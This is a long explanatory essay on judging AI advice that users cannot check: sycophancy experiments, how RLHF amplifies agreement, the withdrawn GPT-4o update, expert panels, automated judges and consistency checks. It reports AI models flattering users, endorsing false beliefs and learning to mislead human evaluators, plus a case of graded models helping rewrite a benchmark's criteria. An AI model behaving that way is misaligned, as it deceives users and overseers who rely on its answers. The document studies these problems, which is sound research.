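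Each person read descriptions of ten of the decisions and said which way they were leaning on each. Then they either went straight to their final choice, chatted with an ordinary AI model for about three minutes, or chatted with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary model was sycophantic, as about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With the extra instructions, the figure was 77 per cent.

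Without a chat, the two camps' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, moving both camps by similar amounts. If the standard deviation of gifts to the stranger were one dollar, the generous camp would have given 11 cents less after the chat and the mean camp 10 cents more. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that the camps would move apart.

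Still, the more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about where it would have been with no chat, so the extra agreement cancelled the benefit. Users also rated these conversations 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if users simply liked flattery.

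Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount what they expect. An employer who knows that every reference is kind reads "competent" as faint praise, but can still learn something from a kind letter. Similarly, a user who is used to agreeable chatbots may discount some of the agreement and still learn from the facts. In support of this, the choices of people who use AI at least weekly converged more than other people's, and choices converged more where the chatbot stated more objective facts.

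This experiment differs too much from the *Science* study to count as a failed replication. Conlon and Schwardmann compare a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to consult one. Cheng and colleagues compare it with a critical adviser, which is more useful to a company deciding how its chatbot should respond. The tasks also differ. A chatbot that explains how tax bands work can give users information they lacked, but in a family quarrel it has only the user's account. Conlon and Schwardmann also recorded choices, while the main results in *Science* are stated feelings and intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but deciding whether to share $3 with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a brother.

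People's answers can also converge without improving. A chatbot that told everybody to send the stranger $1.50 would bring the camps together whether or not that was good advice. On the tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so the information evidently helped there. On the other tasks, nobody can say whether people moved towards better choices or only towards the AI model's opinion.

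The two studies tested different amounts of sycophancy, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether users like it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, covered more of the range. They tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, without instructions and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree at almost any cost. About 200 people discussed policy questions with it, such as a ban on single-use plastics, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without instructions.

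So b appears to level off. Users rate an adviser lower for disagreeing, but once it is as agreeable as an ordinary chatbot, more agreement does not raise its ratings. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* fits this pattern, since people in its three experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs. This is mildly reassuring about where the market is heading, but it makes user approval a poor way to detect excessive agreement. When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user push back repeatedly on factual questions, the version that agreed in almost all circumstances was accurate 8.7 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent for the version without instructions. People who discussed plastics and emails with these two versions gave them similar ratings.

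### How training magnifies a small bias

When developers train on ratings, a bias too slight to matter in a single rating can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how large. They start from a base model that gives each possible answer y to a request with probability π_base(y). The reward model scores each answer r(y), and training looks for the probabilities that make the average reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting, as high as possible. The penalty has weight 1/β, so a larger β means harder training. The best solution has a simple form:

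π_trained(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is the average weight over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Now let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's view and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the share of agreeing answers is

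share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training increases agreement exactly when the base model's agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than its other answers.

Suppose a base model agrees with the user half the time, and agreement gets a reward of 1.0 and correction 0.5. With β = 2, an agreeing answer has weight e^2, or 7.39, and a correcting answer has weight e^1, or 2.72. The average weight, Z, is 5.05. After training, the share of agreeing answers is 0.5 × 7.39 / 5.05, or about 73 per cent. The covariance between agreement and weight is 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.39 − 2.72), or 1.17, and dividing it by Z gives the same rise of 23 points.

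In the standard reward model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters preferred the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. Training has turned that preference into 73 per cent agreement, and with β = 4 agreement would reach 88 per cent. Even if raters prefer agreement only 52 per cent of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.08, the model would agree 69 per cent of the time with β = 10.

The effect also depends on how uncertain the base model is. If it agrees with a particular mistake only 1 per cent of the time, the rewards in the first example would raise that to just 2.7 per cent, because training multiplies a rate that starts out small. A model that reliably names Canberra as the capital of Australia will therefore probably still do so when a user thinks it is Sydney. On whether a man should forgive his brother, the base model may well give both answers often, so training can increase agreement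 much more.

A majority preference for agreement is not enough to tilt the reward towards it, however, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections, but only 55 per cent of the time, and they prefer the tenth correction to the agreeing answer 95 per cent of the time because it is so good. The reward model uses the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, which are +0.20 for each of the nine comparisons and −2.94 for the tenth. These add up to −1.14, so on average the reward favours correction.

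Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which has much the same effect as training. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less often on the rest, which is the direction the theory predicted. Rewards therefore reduced sycophancy on most of the questions. But the reward models had a considerable advantage, because all the questions had known answers that a good reward model could recognise.

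### Training on users' own ratings

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signals that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the favourable numbers.

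In a January 2026 paper, Anthropic researchers reported a similar pattern in ordinary use. They searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that everyone was persecuting the user or by writing a message to a partner for the user to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential to distort. People whose judgment is getting worse have difficulty noticing it, and they use that same judgment to rate the conversation.

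### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Approval could mislead developers even more if a model that learns to please raters also learns to hide its mistakes from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened without anyone intending it. The researchers trained models with RLHF to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as right rose by 24.1 per cent for the stories and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

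Many later papers cited this as evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. Then, for the 2026 edition of the same conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the work and its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* While trying to build on the work, they noticed that the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, to about 98 per cent of the questions. The reason seemed to be that the software had cut the stories short. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model was given none of the story. Since the model being trained could seldom be right, and the reward model had no way to check when it was, training could only reward persuasive arguments.

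Chandna and colleagues restored the stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller repairs. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they found no sign that the model was gaming its reward. They had the resources to check only one version of the story task, and they did not repeat the part in which people judged the answers. On the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problems, but they did not rerun the training. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, since human judges often lack the time to read a long source.

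The original result now looks like weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because developers normally make sure a model can read the text it has to answer questions about. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has had such effects in products trained on users' feedback.

The disputed set-up is unrealistic for questions about stories but quite realistic for the treaty memo, because the officials who grade the memo also lack the facts that would settle it. Nobody can supply those facts by restoring a missing text. This is a reason to take the worry seriously, but it is not evidence that the effect occurs. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy.

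### Ratings that change when nothing else has

Some raters may have no settled preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and a rating of 0 to the same request in different words.

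These are the most striking cases, and three pairs of requests that meant the same thing give a fairer summary. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues relate this to decades of research on surveys, in which people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Perhaps the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. People are likely to rate much of the advice they ask for about values in the same way.

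Random inconsistency does little harm if developers have enough ratings. If 100 raters are each off by about 20 points in random directions, their average will be off by only about 2. But if every rater gives agreeable answers 5 extra points, adding more raters won't reduce that error. Sycophancy is therefore usually the bigger problem for a company with millions of ratings, while inconsistency matters more when only three or four people grade each answer.

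Ghafouri and colleagues found, however, that the inconsistency was partly systematic. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The choice of raters therefore affects the verdicts considerably, but the reversals don't show which verdicts were right. Strict raters may be more consistent partly because they give nearly everything a high harm score. Inattention probably explains some of the pattern, though the pattern persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. Experts might rate more consistently without necessarily judging better.

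### What reduces sycophancy

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to put accuracy first and to change its answer only for new evidence or a good reason. When Naveed and Fain did this, their model's accuracy under repeated pressure rose from 59.6 to 81.9 per cent. In a separate test in which users stated their opinions, the model agreed with them 54.8 per cent of the time, down from 71.7 per cent without the instruction. But people rated the instructed version lower for respect, satisfaction and trust, and the emails they wrote with its help were no better than those of other participants. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore reject the more accurate one.

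Making an agreeable reply sound less warm doesn't seem to reduce its influence if the content stays the same. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants warm, human-sounding replies and others neutral, machine-like ones, and agreement affected both groups' judgments equally. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system, but it influenced them just as much. Training a model to be warm, however, can change what it says as well as how it says it. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

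In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 83 people in which a chatbot that consistently opposed participants' arguments shifted their opinions more than one that supported them. They take this as a sign of openness, but an adviser that opposes everything will also talk some people out of correct views. Like a sycophant, it has the fault of basing its answers on what the user thinks.

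Giving better information may be an easier way to win approval than flattery. Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, more than twice the penalty for extra sycophancy. GPT-5.2 also brought the two camps closer together at least as effectively. A developer can therefore raise ratings without flattering users, as long as they can recognise the improvement.

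Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward before training by subtracting an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that one value of λ stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the result as little as possible. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, λ is 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal and keeps agreement at 50 per cent. They have not tested this exact correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at a view, and a list of requests in which the user is mistaken. Developers can compile such a list for capital cities and arithmetic, but to include the request from the man who stopped speaking to his brother, they would first have to decide whether he was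 wrong.

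## Panels of experts as judges

If users are poor judges of advice, it makes sense to ask people who know more about the subject. A hospital can hire cardiologists to grade an AI system's answers about chest pain. On questions of strategy or morality, someone first has to decide who the experts are, and that person usually can't check the experts' answers any better than the AI system's.

### How a novice can choose between experts

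Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice has neither, so he can't mark the experts' answers himself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might use instead:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
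- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences;
- interests or biases that might distort an expert's opinion;
- each expert's track record.

Arguments can help even a novice who only half follows them. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to trust the first. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a coached witness can give them without knowing more. Such replies call for even more caution when they come from an AI adviser, because it can produce them very easily.

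Licences and degrees are also less reliable signs of skill when the panelist is an AI system. The years of training that prepare a lawyer for the bar exam usually also teach them to notice when a client is leaving something out, but an AI system can pass the exam without having learned to do this. Agreement among AI panelists also means little if they are copies of the same model.

Evidence about interests remains more useful. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice who doesn't understand the subject can still find out who built an AI adviser and what they stand to gain from its answer.

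Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. This works as well for an AI system as for a person, but moral advice never becomes checkable in this way.

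When advice can't be checked against ground truth, the main evidence left is appraisal by qualified people, which a panel provides. But a novice then has to choose the panel. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem of how novices can identify experts. A company that has to grade its chatbot's answers can hardly take that option, though philosophers can.

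### When experience makes an expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to map their disagreements about expert judgment and found few, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' errors and Klein admired the skill of firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they explain that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

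Some strategic work meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein say that in warfare, as in poker, better moves reliably improve the odds, even though luck decides many outcomes. A union negotiator who has settled forty strikes has seen each employer respond to an offer, usually within weeks. But an official who advises on whether to enlarge a military alliance may see only three such decisions in a career, and historians will still disagree about all three when she retires. Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

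Philosophers never get feedback on whether their ethical verdicts are right, but they do get quick feedback on their arguments, because colleagues tell them when they have missed a distinction or assumed what they set out to prove. Thirty years of teaching medical ethics may therefore make a philosopher very good at finding faults in an argument about euthanasia without making her any more likely to be right about euthanasia. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated" and think it is the rule among professionals, such as auditors who may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. They also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to the limits of her skill.

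These conditions apply to intuition, meaning answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A panel that spends a week writing out its reasons is deliberating, which it may do well without feedback. However, philosophers who reason by reflective equilibrium still rely on intuitions about particular cases, and nobody has been able to train those intuitions.

### Whether there are moral experts

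By Goldman's definition, a moral expert must hold many more true moral beliefs than most people do, so nobody qualifies if there are no moral truths. If moral truths do exist, experts are still hard to identify, because philosophers who have studied abortion or meat-eating all their lives contradict one another. If they split evenly on whether eating meat is wrong, half of them are mistaken, and an outsider can't tell which half.

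In a 1972 defence of moral expertise, Peter Singer argued that someone who knows the arguments and has time to collect the facts and think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. A defender can add that ethicists are less divided than their disputes make them seem, since practically none of them would defend slavery. But practically nobody else would either, so this agreement doesn't show that ethicists know more than other people.

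Goldman also describes a weaker sense of "expert", in which an expert knows the evidence and arguments on a question and what the leading people in the field think of them, whether or not the expert's own answer is right. Moral philosophers are clearly experts in this sense. A related proposal treats an expert as an adviser instead of an authority. A patient deciding whether to stop treatment can learn from an ethicist which considerations he has overlooked, and then decide for himself.

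On either view, a panel of ethicists is well qualified to mark an answer down for ignoring a serious argument, but much less qualified to judge whether its verdict is right. If moral truths exist and careful thought tends to find them, the panel's verdicts are also evidence of what is right, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

### GPT-4 against a newspaper's ethicist

In autumn 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked a panel to judge moral advice without knowing who had written it (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*). The researchers took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style and asked it to respond to the same dilemmas. The judges were 18 ethics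 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 MBA students and 100 people from an online research platform. Some rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and others read both Appiah's and GPT-4's answers and chose the more useful one.

The ratings hardly differed. In the direct comparisons, the online raters chose GPT-4's answer 59.6 per cent of the time, the experts 55.5 per cent and the students 51.3 per cent. Only the online raters' figure differs significantly from an even split. One expert never responded, and only 11 made direct comparisons, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the experts runs from roughly 34 to 75 per cent. The experts may have had no preference, or a clear preference in either direction.

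GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current AI advice, but it is more useful as a lesson in how to run a panel. In a second experiment, with 642 people, participants chose GPT-4's answers 53.7 per cent of the time when they didn't know the source and 46.8 per cent when they did, although the answers were the same. Professional training doesn't seem to remove this bias against AI. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a newer blind comparison, mental health clinicians rated GPT-4's psychological advice at least as highly as that of experts in a Swedish newspaper's advice column. The clinicians couldn't tell which answers came from GPT-4, but they gave higher marks to those they believed an expert had written.

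The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to using crowds as judges. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he said that people who read an answer quickly might have trouble accepting a conclusion Appiah had reached after long thought, and that it was wrong to assume their average judgment was more reliable than Appiah's. The objection applies to the 100 online raters at Wharton. It applies even more to *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 online raters compared Appiah's advice with that of the later GPT-4o and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

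*Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, independently supports Marcus's worry that casual readers don't attend closely to reasons. Participants were no more willing to accept moral advice that came with reasons than advice without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. But the objection applies much less to professors of ethics. It also assumes that Appiah's long thought made his answers better, which is likely, but a test would have to establish it.

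According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah's explanation was that the AI system was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". If so, a blind vote may reward whichever answer is closest to what readers already think. But that can't fully explain the results, because on four of the 20 dilemmas people were less keen on AI advice after reading it than before. These dilemmas were mostly less emotional, such as whether to move somebody's unattended beach gear. On these, Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

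### Turning a panel into an automated judge

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every answer a chatbot gives. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, October 2026) describes how to build an AI judge that imitates them. All five authors have a commercial interest in the method's success because they work for Forum AI, which builds such judges and can include tasks for particular customers in its tests. They tried the method on AI systems' answers about news and politics, grading qualities including neutrality and the standard of the sources.

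The process began with interviews in which senior practitioners, such as former heads of intelligence agencies, looked at actual AI answers and explained what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds. The company recruits from across the political spectrum and favours people whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge.

A small group of in-house experts then turned the interviews into written standards. The standard for neutrality is a flowchart. The rater first identifies the kind of request, then applies the rules for that kind. If the user asked for the case for one side, the answer passes if it makes that case and fails if it refuses. If the question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. The rater finishes with a single verdict on whether the answer is approximately neutral.

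Two further experts produced a labelled set by applying the standards to the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. When experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the company treats the standard as unclear and rewrites it. If the case is one on which reasonable people disagree, a larger group considers it and votes if necessary.

The last step is calibration. Engineers run the AI judge on the labelled answers, find the standards on which it agrees least with the experts, adjust the judge and try again. They do not change the standards at this stage. They stop when the judge's agreement with the experts no longer improves or is about as high as the experts' agreement with each other. Finally, they test the judge on labelled answers they did not use for the adjustments.

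Such a copy might outperform the people it imitates. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, evidently because the models applied the same rules every time. But consistency removes only random error, so the models would have kept any mistake that the clinicians shared.

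### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two raters give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because raters who barely look at the answers will still agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between the raters, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect if they had assigned the same labels at random. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

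Suppose two raters each label 100 answers "sound" or "unsound". They both call 85 sound and 5 unsound, and they disagree about 10. They agree on 90 per cent of the answers, and 90 per cent of their 200 labels are "sound". If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 18 per cent of the answers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. The low figure is fair, because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsound. If half the labels had been "unsound", the expected disagreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 90 per cent agreement would have given an alpha of 0.8.

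Forum AI aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67. Its two experts reached 0.72 on neutrality, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.83. Since about three in five of the test answers failed, this alpha means the experts disagreed on roughly one answer in eight. Alpha was 0.65, just below the target, on whether a non-neutral answer leaned left, right or neither way.

The AI judge's F1 score on neutrality was 0.86, with precision and recall both about 0.86. Precision is the share of answers given a label by the judge that the experts gave the same label. Recall is the share of answers given a label by the experts that the judge gave the same label. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

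The judge did much worse on the overall quality of an answer's sources. It was quite good at sorting individual citations into categories such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. But when Goldfarb and colleagues combined these classifications into a score for each answer, the rank correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the judge would pick the answer whose sources the experts scored higher in about 63 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. A developer who trained a chatbot on these overall scores would often reward the answer with worse sources.

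Two AI coding agents that designed their own judges without expert help did worse still, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model alone can't close the gap. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the agents received neither the experts' labels nor their definition of a bad source, and got only one round of revision. An agent given 200 labelled citations might have done nearly as well as the company's judge without any interviews.

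### Marking moral reasoning against a checklist

In rubric benchmarks, experts write criteria for judging an answer instead of giving an overall verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), the collection of moral dilemmas whose scores Zhu and Lazar disputed, 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100.

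Two experts independently checked whether answers met the criteria, and their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa (a close relative of alpha) of 0.75. But this was fairly easy to judge. Two people can agree that an answer mentions the patient's privacy and still disagree about how much privacy matters. The experts who wrote the lists had already decided how much each criterion mattered when they set the weights.

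The developers also tested whether the lists favour a particular conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality answers on opposite sides. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, with no significant difference. This suggests that the scoring is fair to both sides, and it also means that the score can't be used to decide which side to take. Both averages are low, however, given that the experts were trying to write excellent answers.

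The wording of the criteria may be part of the explanation. Zhu and Lazar compared criteria from the philosophers with criteria from AI models that covered much the same moral point. The same answers met the philosophers' versions 81.4 per cent of the time and the models' versions 89.4 per cent. The philosophers tended to add conditions, such as requiring a response to be both suitable and humane. A grader who wants a hard test can defend the added conditions, but the 8-point difference then reflects how the criteria were worded more than moral reasoning.

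Two of the systems being scored helped rewrite the lists that raised every system's score. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. After the changes, the mean score was 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models of early 2026, scored 90.2. It seems far more likely that the revised test is too easy to tell these two models apart than that Gemma reasons about morality almost as well as Claude.

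### Why agreement doesn't establish soundness

Alpha measures only reliability, so two experts who had to pass every memo shorter than ten pages would reach an alpha of 1. Rewriting standards until experts agree, as Forum AI does, raises alpha whether it makes a vague standard clearer or replaces an important quality that is hard to judge with a trivial one that is easy to judge.

The verdict can also depend on who is on the panel. Suppose a city asks an AI adviser whether to close its centre to cars, and the AI recommends closing it. Five public-health doctors might all judge that advice sound, and five shopkeepers might all judge it unsound. Each panel would agree perfectly, and an AI judge calibrated on either would reproduce that panel's view. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a different panel of equally qualified experts would have given materially different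 labels. A simple but expensive test would be to recruit a second panel separately, have it write its own standards, and compare the two panels' verdicts on the same answers.

Experts who trained together may agree because they learned the same mistake. Goldman works out when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose half of all answers are sound, and an expert approves 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the others. The expert's approval raises the probability that an answer is sound from 50 to 80 per cent. Approval from a second, equally good expert who judges independently raises it to 94 per cent, and five such independent approvals would raise it to 99.9 per cent.

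But if Y is X's former student and repeats X's approvals nine times out of ten, whether or not X is right, the probability stays at 80 per cent. What matters is whether

P(Y approves | X approves, answer sound) > P(Y approves | X approves, answer unsound)

Goldman calls someone who fails this condition a "non-discriminating reflector". Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. If able students keep choosing X as their teacher, that is a reason to trust X's approval a little more, though it is much weaker evidence than an independent opinion from each student. Grading in separate rooms stops raters from copying one another, but not from applying what they all learned in the same graduate seminar.

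Majority votes hide disagreement that may be reasonable. Nine experts judging 100 answers might be unanimous on 60 and split five to four on the other 40. Each answer then gets a single label, and an AI judge that matches every label gets a perfect score, even though four of the nine experts disagree with it on 40 answers. Goldfarb and colleagues recognise that their labels lose this information, and plan to mark contested cases so that they can test whether a system can identify when certainty is unwarranted.

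A panel would probably split over the government's memo on the AI treaty. Five members might find the memo fair to the patients who will wait longer for medicines, while four think it sacrifices them for a speculative benefit. If the panel reported only the majority's verdict, the minister would receive a memo marked "sound". The split and the four members' reasons would be more useful to the minister, who will have to answer the same complaint from the patients.

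### AI judges without an answer key

An AI judge can imitate the labels it is given, but new answers have no labels. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026), Han, Zhou and Yuan measured how much a judge depends on seeing the correct answer. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a certain type is, and computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six AI systems answered every question, and 20.4 per cent of their answers were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded all 4,530 answers under three conditions.

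| What the judge saw | Agreement with the truth (kappa) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and correct answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Question, answer and the material the system had retrieved | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

Reading eight passages from the literature barely helped, because they can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices. Two smaller judges did little better than chance when they saw only the question and answer. Both gave first place to the system that had answered from memory, although it was right only 4.2 per cent of the time.

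With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 20.8 per cent of the answers to be correct. This was almost exactly the true figure, but only because it rejected about as many good answers as it accepted bad ones. Anyone who checked only its consistency would also have thought it an excellent judge, because when it graded 300 answers a second time with only the question and answer, it repeated its first verdict in 97.3 per cent of cases.

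Moral and strategic advice may be easier to judge than these questions in some ways. A judge can often find a bad argument by reading it, whereas nobody can work out a median over hundreds of devices just by thinking. A written standard also gives the judge something to check against, although it is not an answer key. But the judge's mistakes could be harder to detect. Han and colleagues could discover the errors only because they had computed the answers in advance. If a judge of moral advice wrongly rejected a third of the good answers, its developers would have no such list to compare its verdicts with, and if the experts who wrote its standards shared the mistake, the judge would pass calibration.

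## Consistency within one adviser and agreement between several

Someone who can't check an answer can still notice when two answers contradict each other. If a surveyor values a house at £300,000 on Monday and £350,000 on Tuesday, and nothing has changed in between, the owner knows that at least one valuation is wrong without knowing what the house is worth. A consistency check applies the same reasoning to an AI adviser. Testers ask it related questions in separate conversations and see whether its answers can all be right at once.

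Suppose the officials ask their adviser how likely the AI agreement is to hold for two years, and it answers 0.60. In a new conversation, they ask how likely the agreement is to fail, and it answers 0.55. The agreement must either hold or fail, so the two chances should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. If the adviser bet at these odds, it would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the agreement holds and 0.55 for a ticket worth 1 if it fails. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the adviser would lose 0.15 whatever happened. The officials can discover the inconsistency in 2026, two years before they learn whether the agreement held. But they still don't know which figure is wrong, and both could be, as they would be if the best estimate of the agreement's chance of holding were 0.90.

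### Contradictions in chess, forecasting and law

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems for consistency when people can't judge whether their answers are correct. Testers look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers themselves. For instance, a football team's chance of winning the World Cup can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage. If a system's answers break this kind of rule, at least one of them is wrong.

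Fluri and colleagues' most interesting case is chess, because chess programs already play far better than people. Nobody can say whether Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest, has evaluated a position correctly. But when a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's score should stay the same. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions, its scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero.

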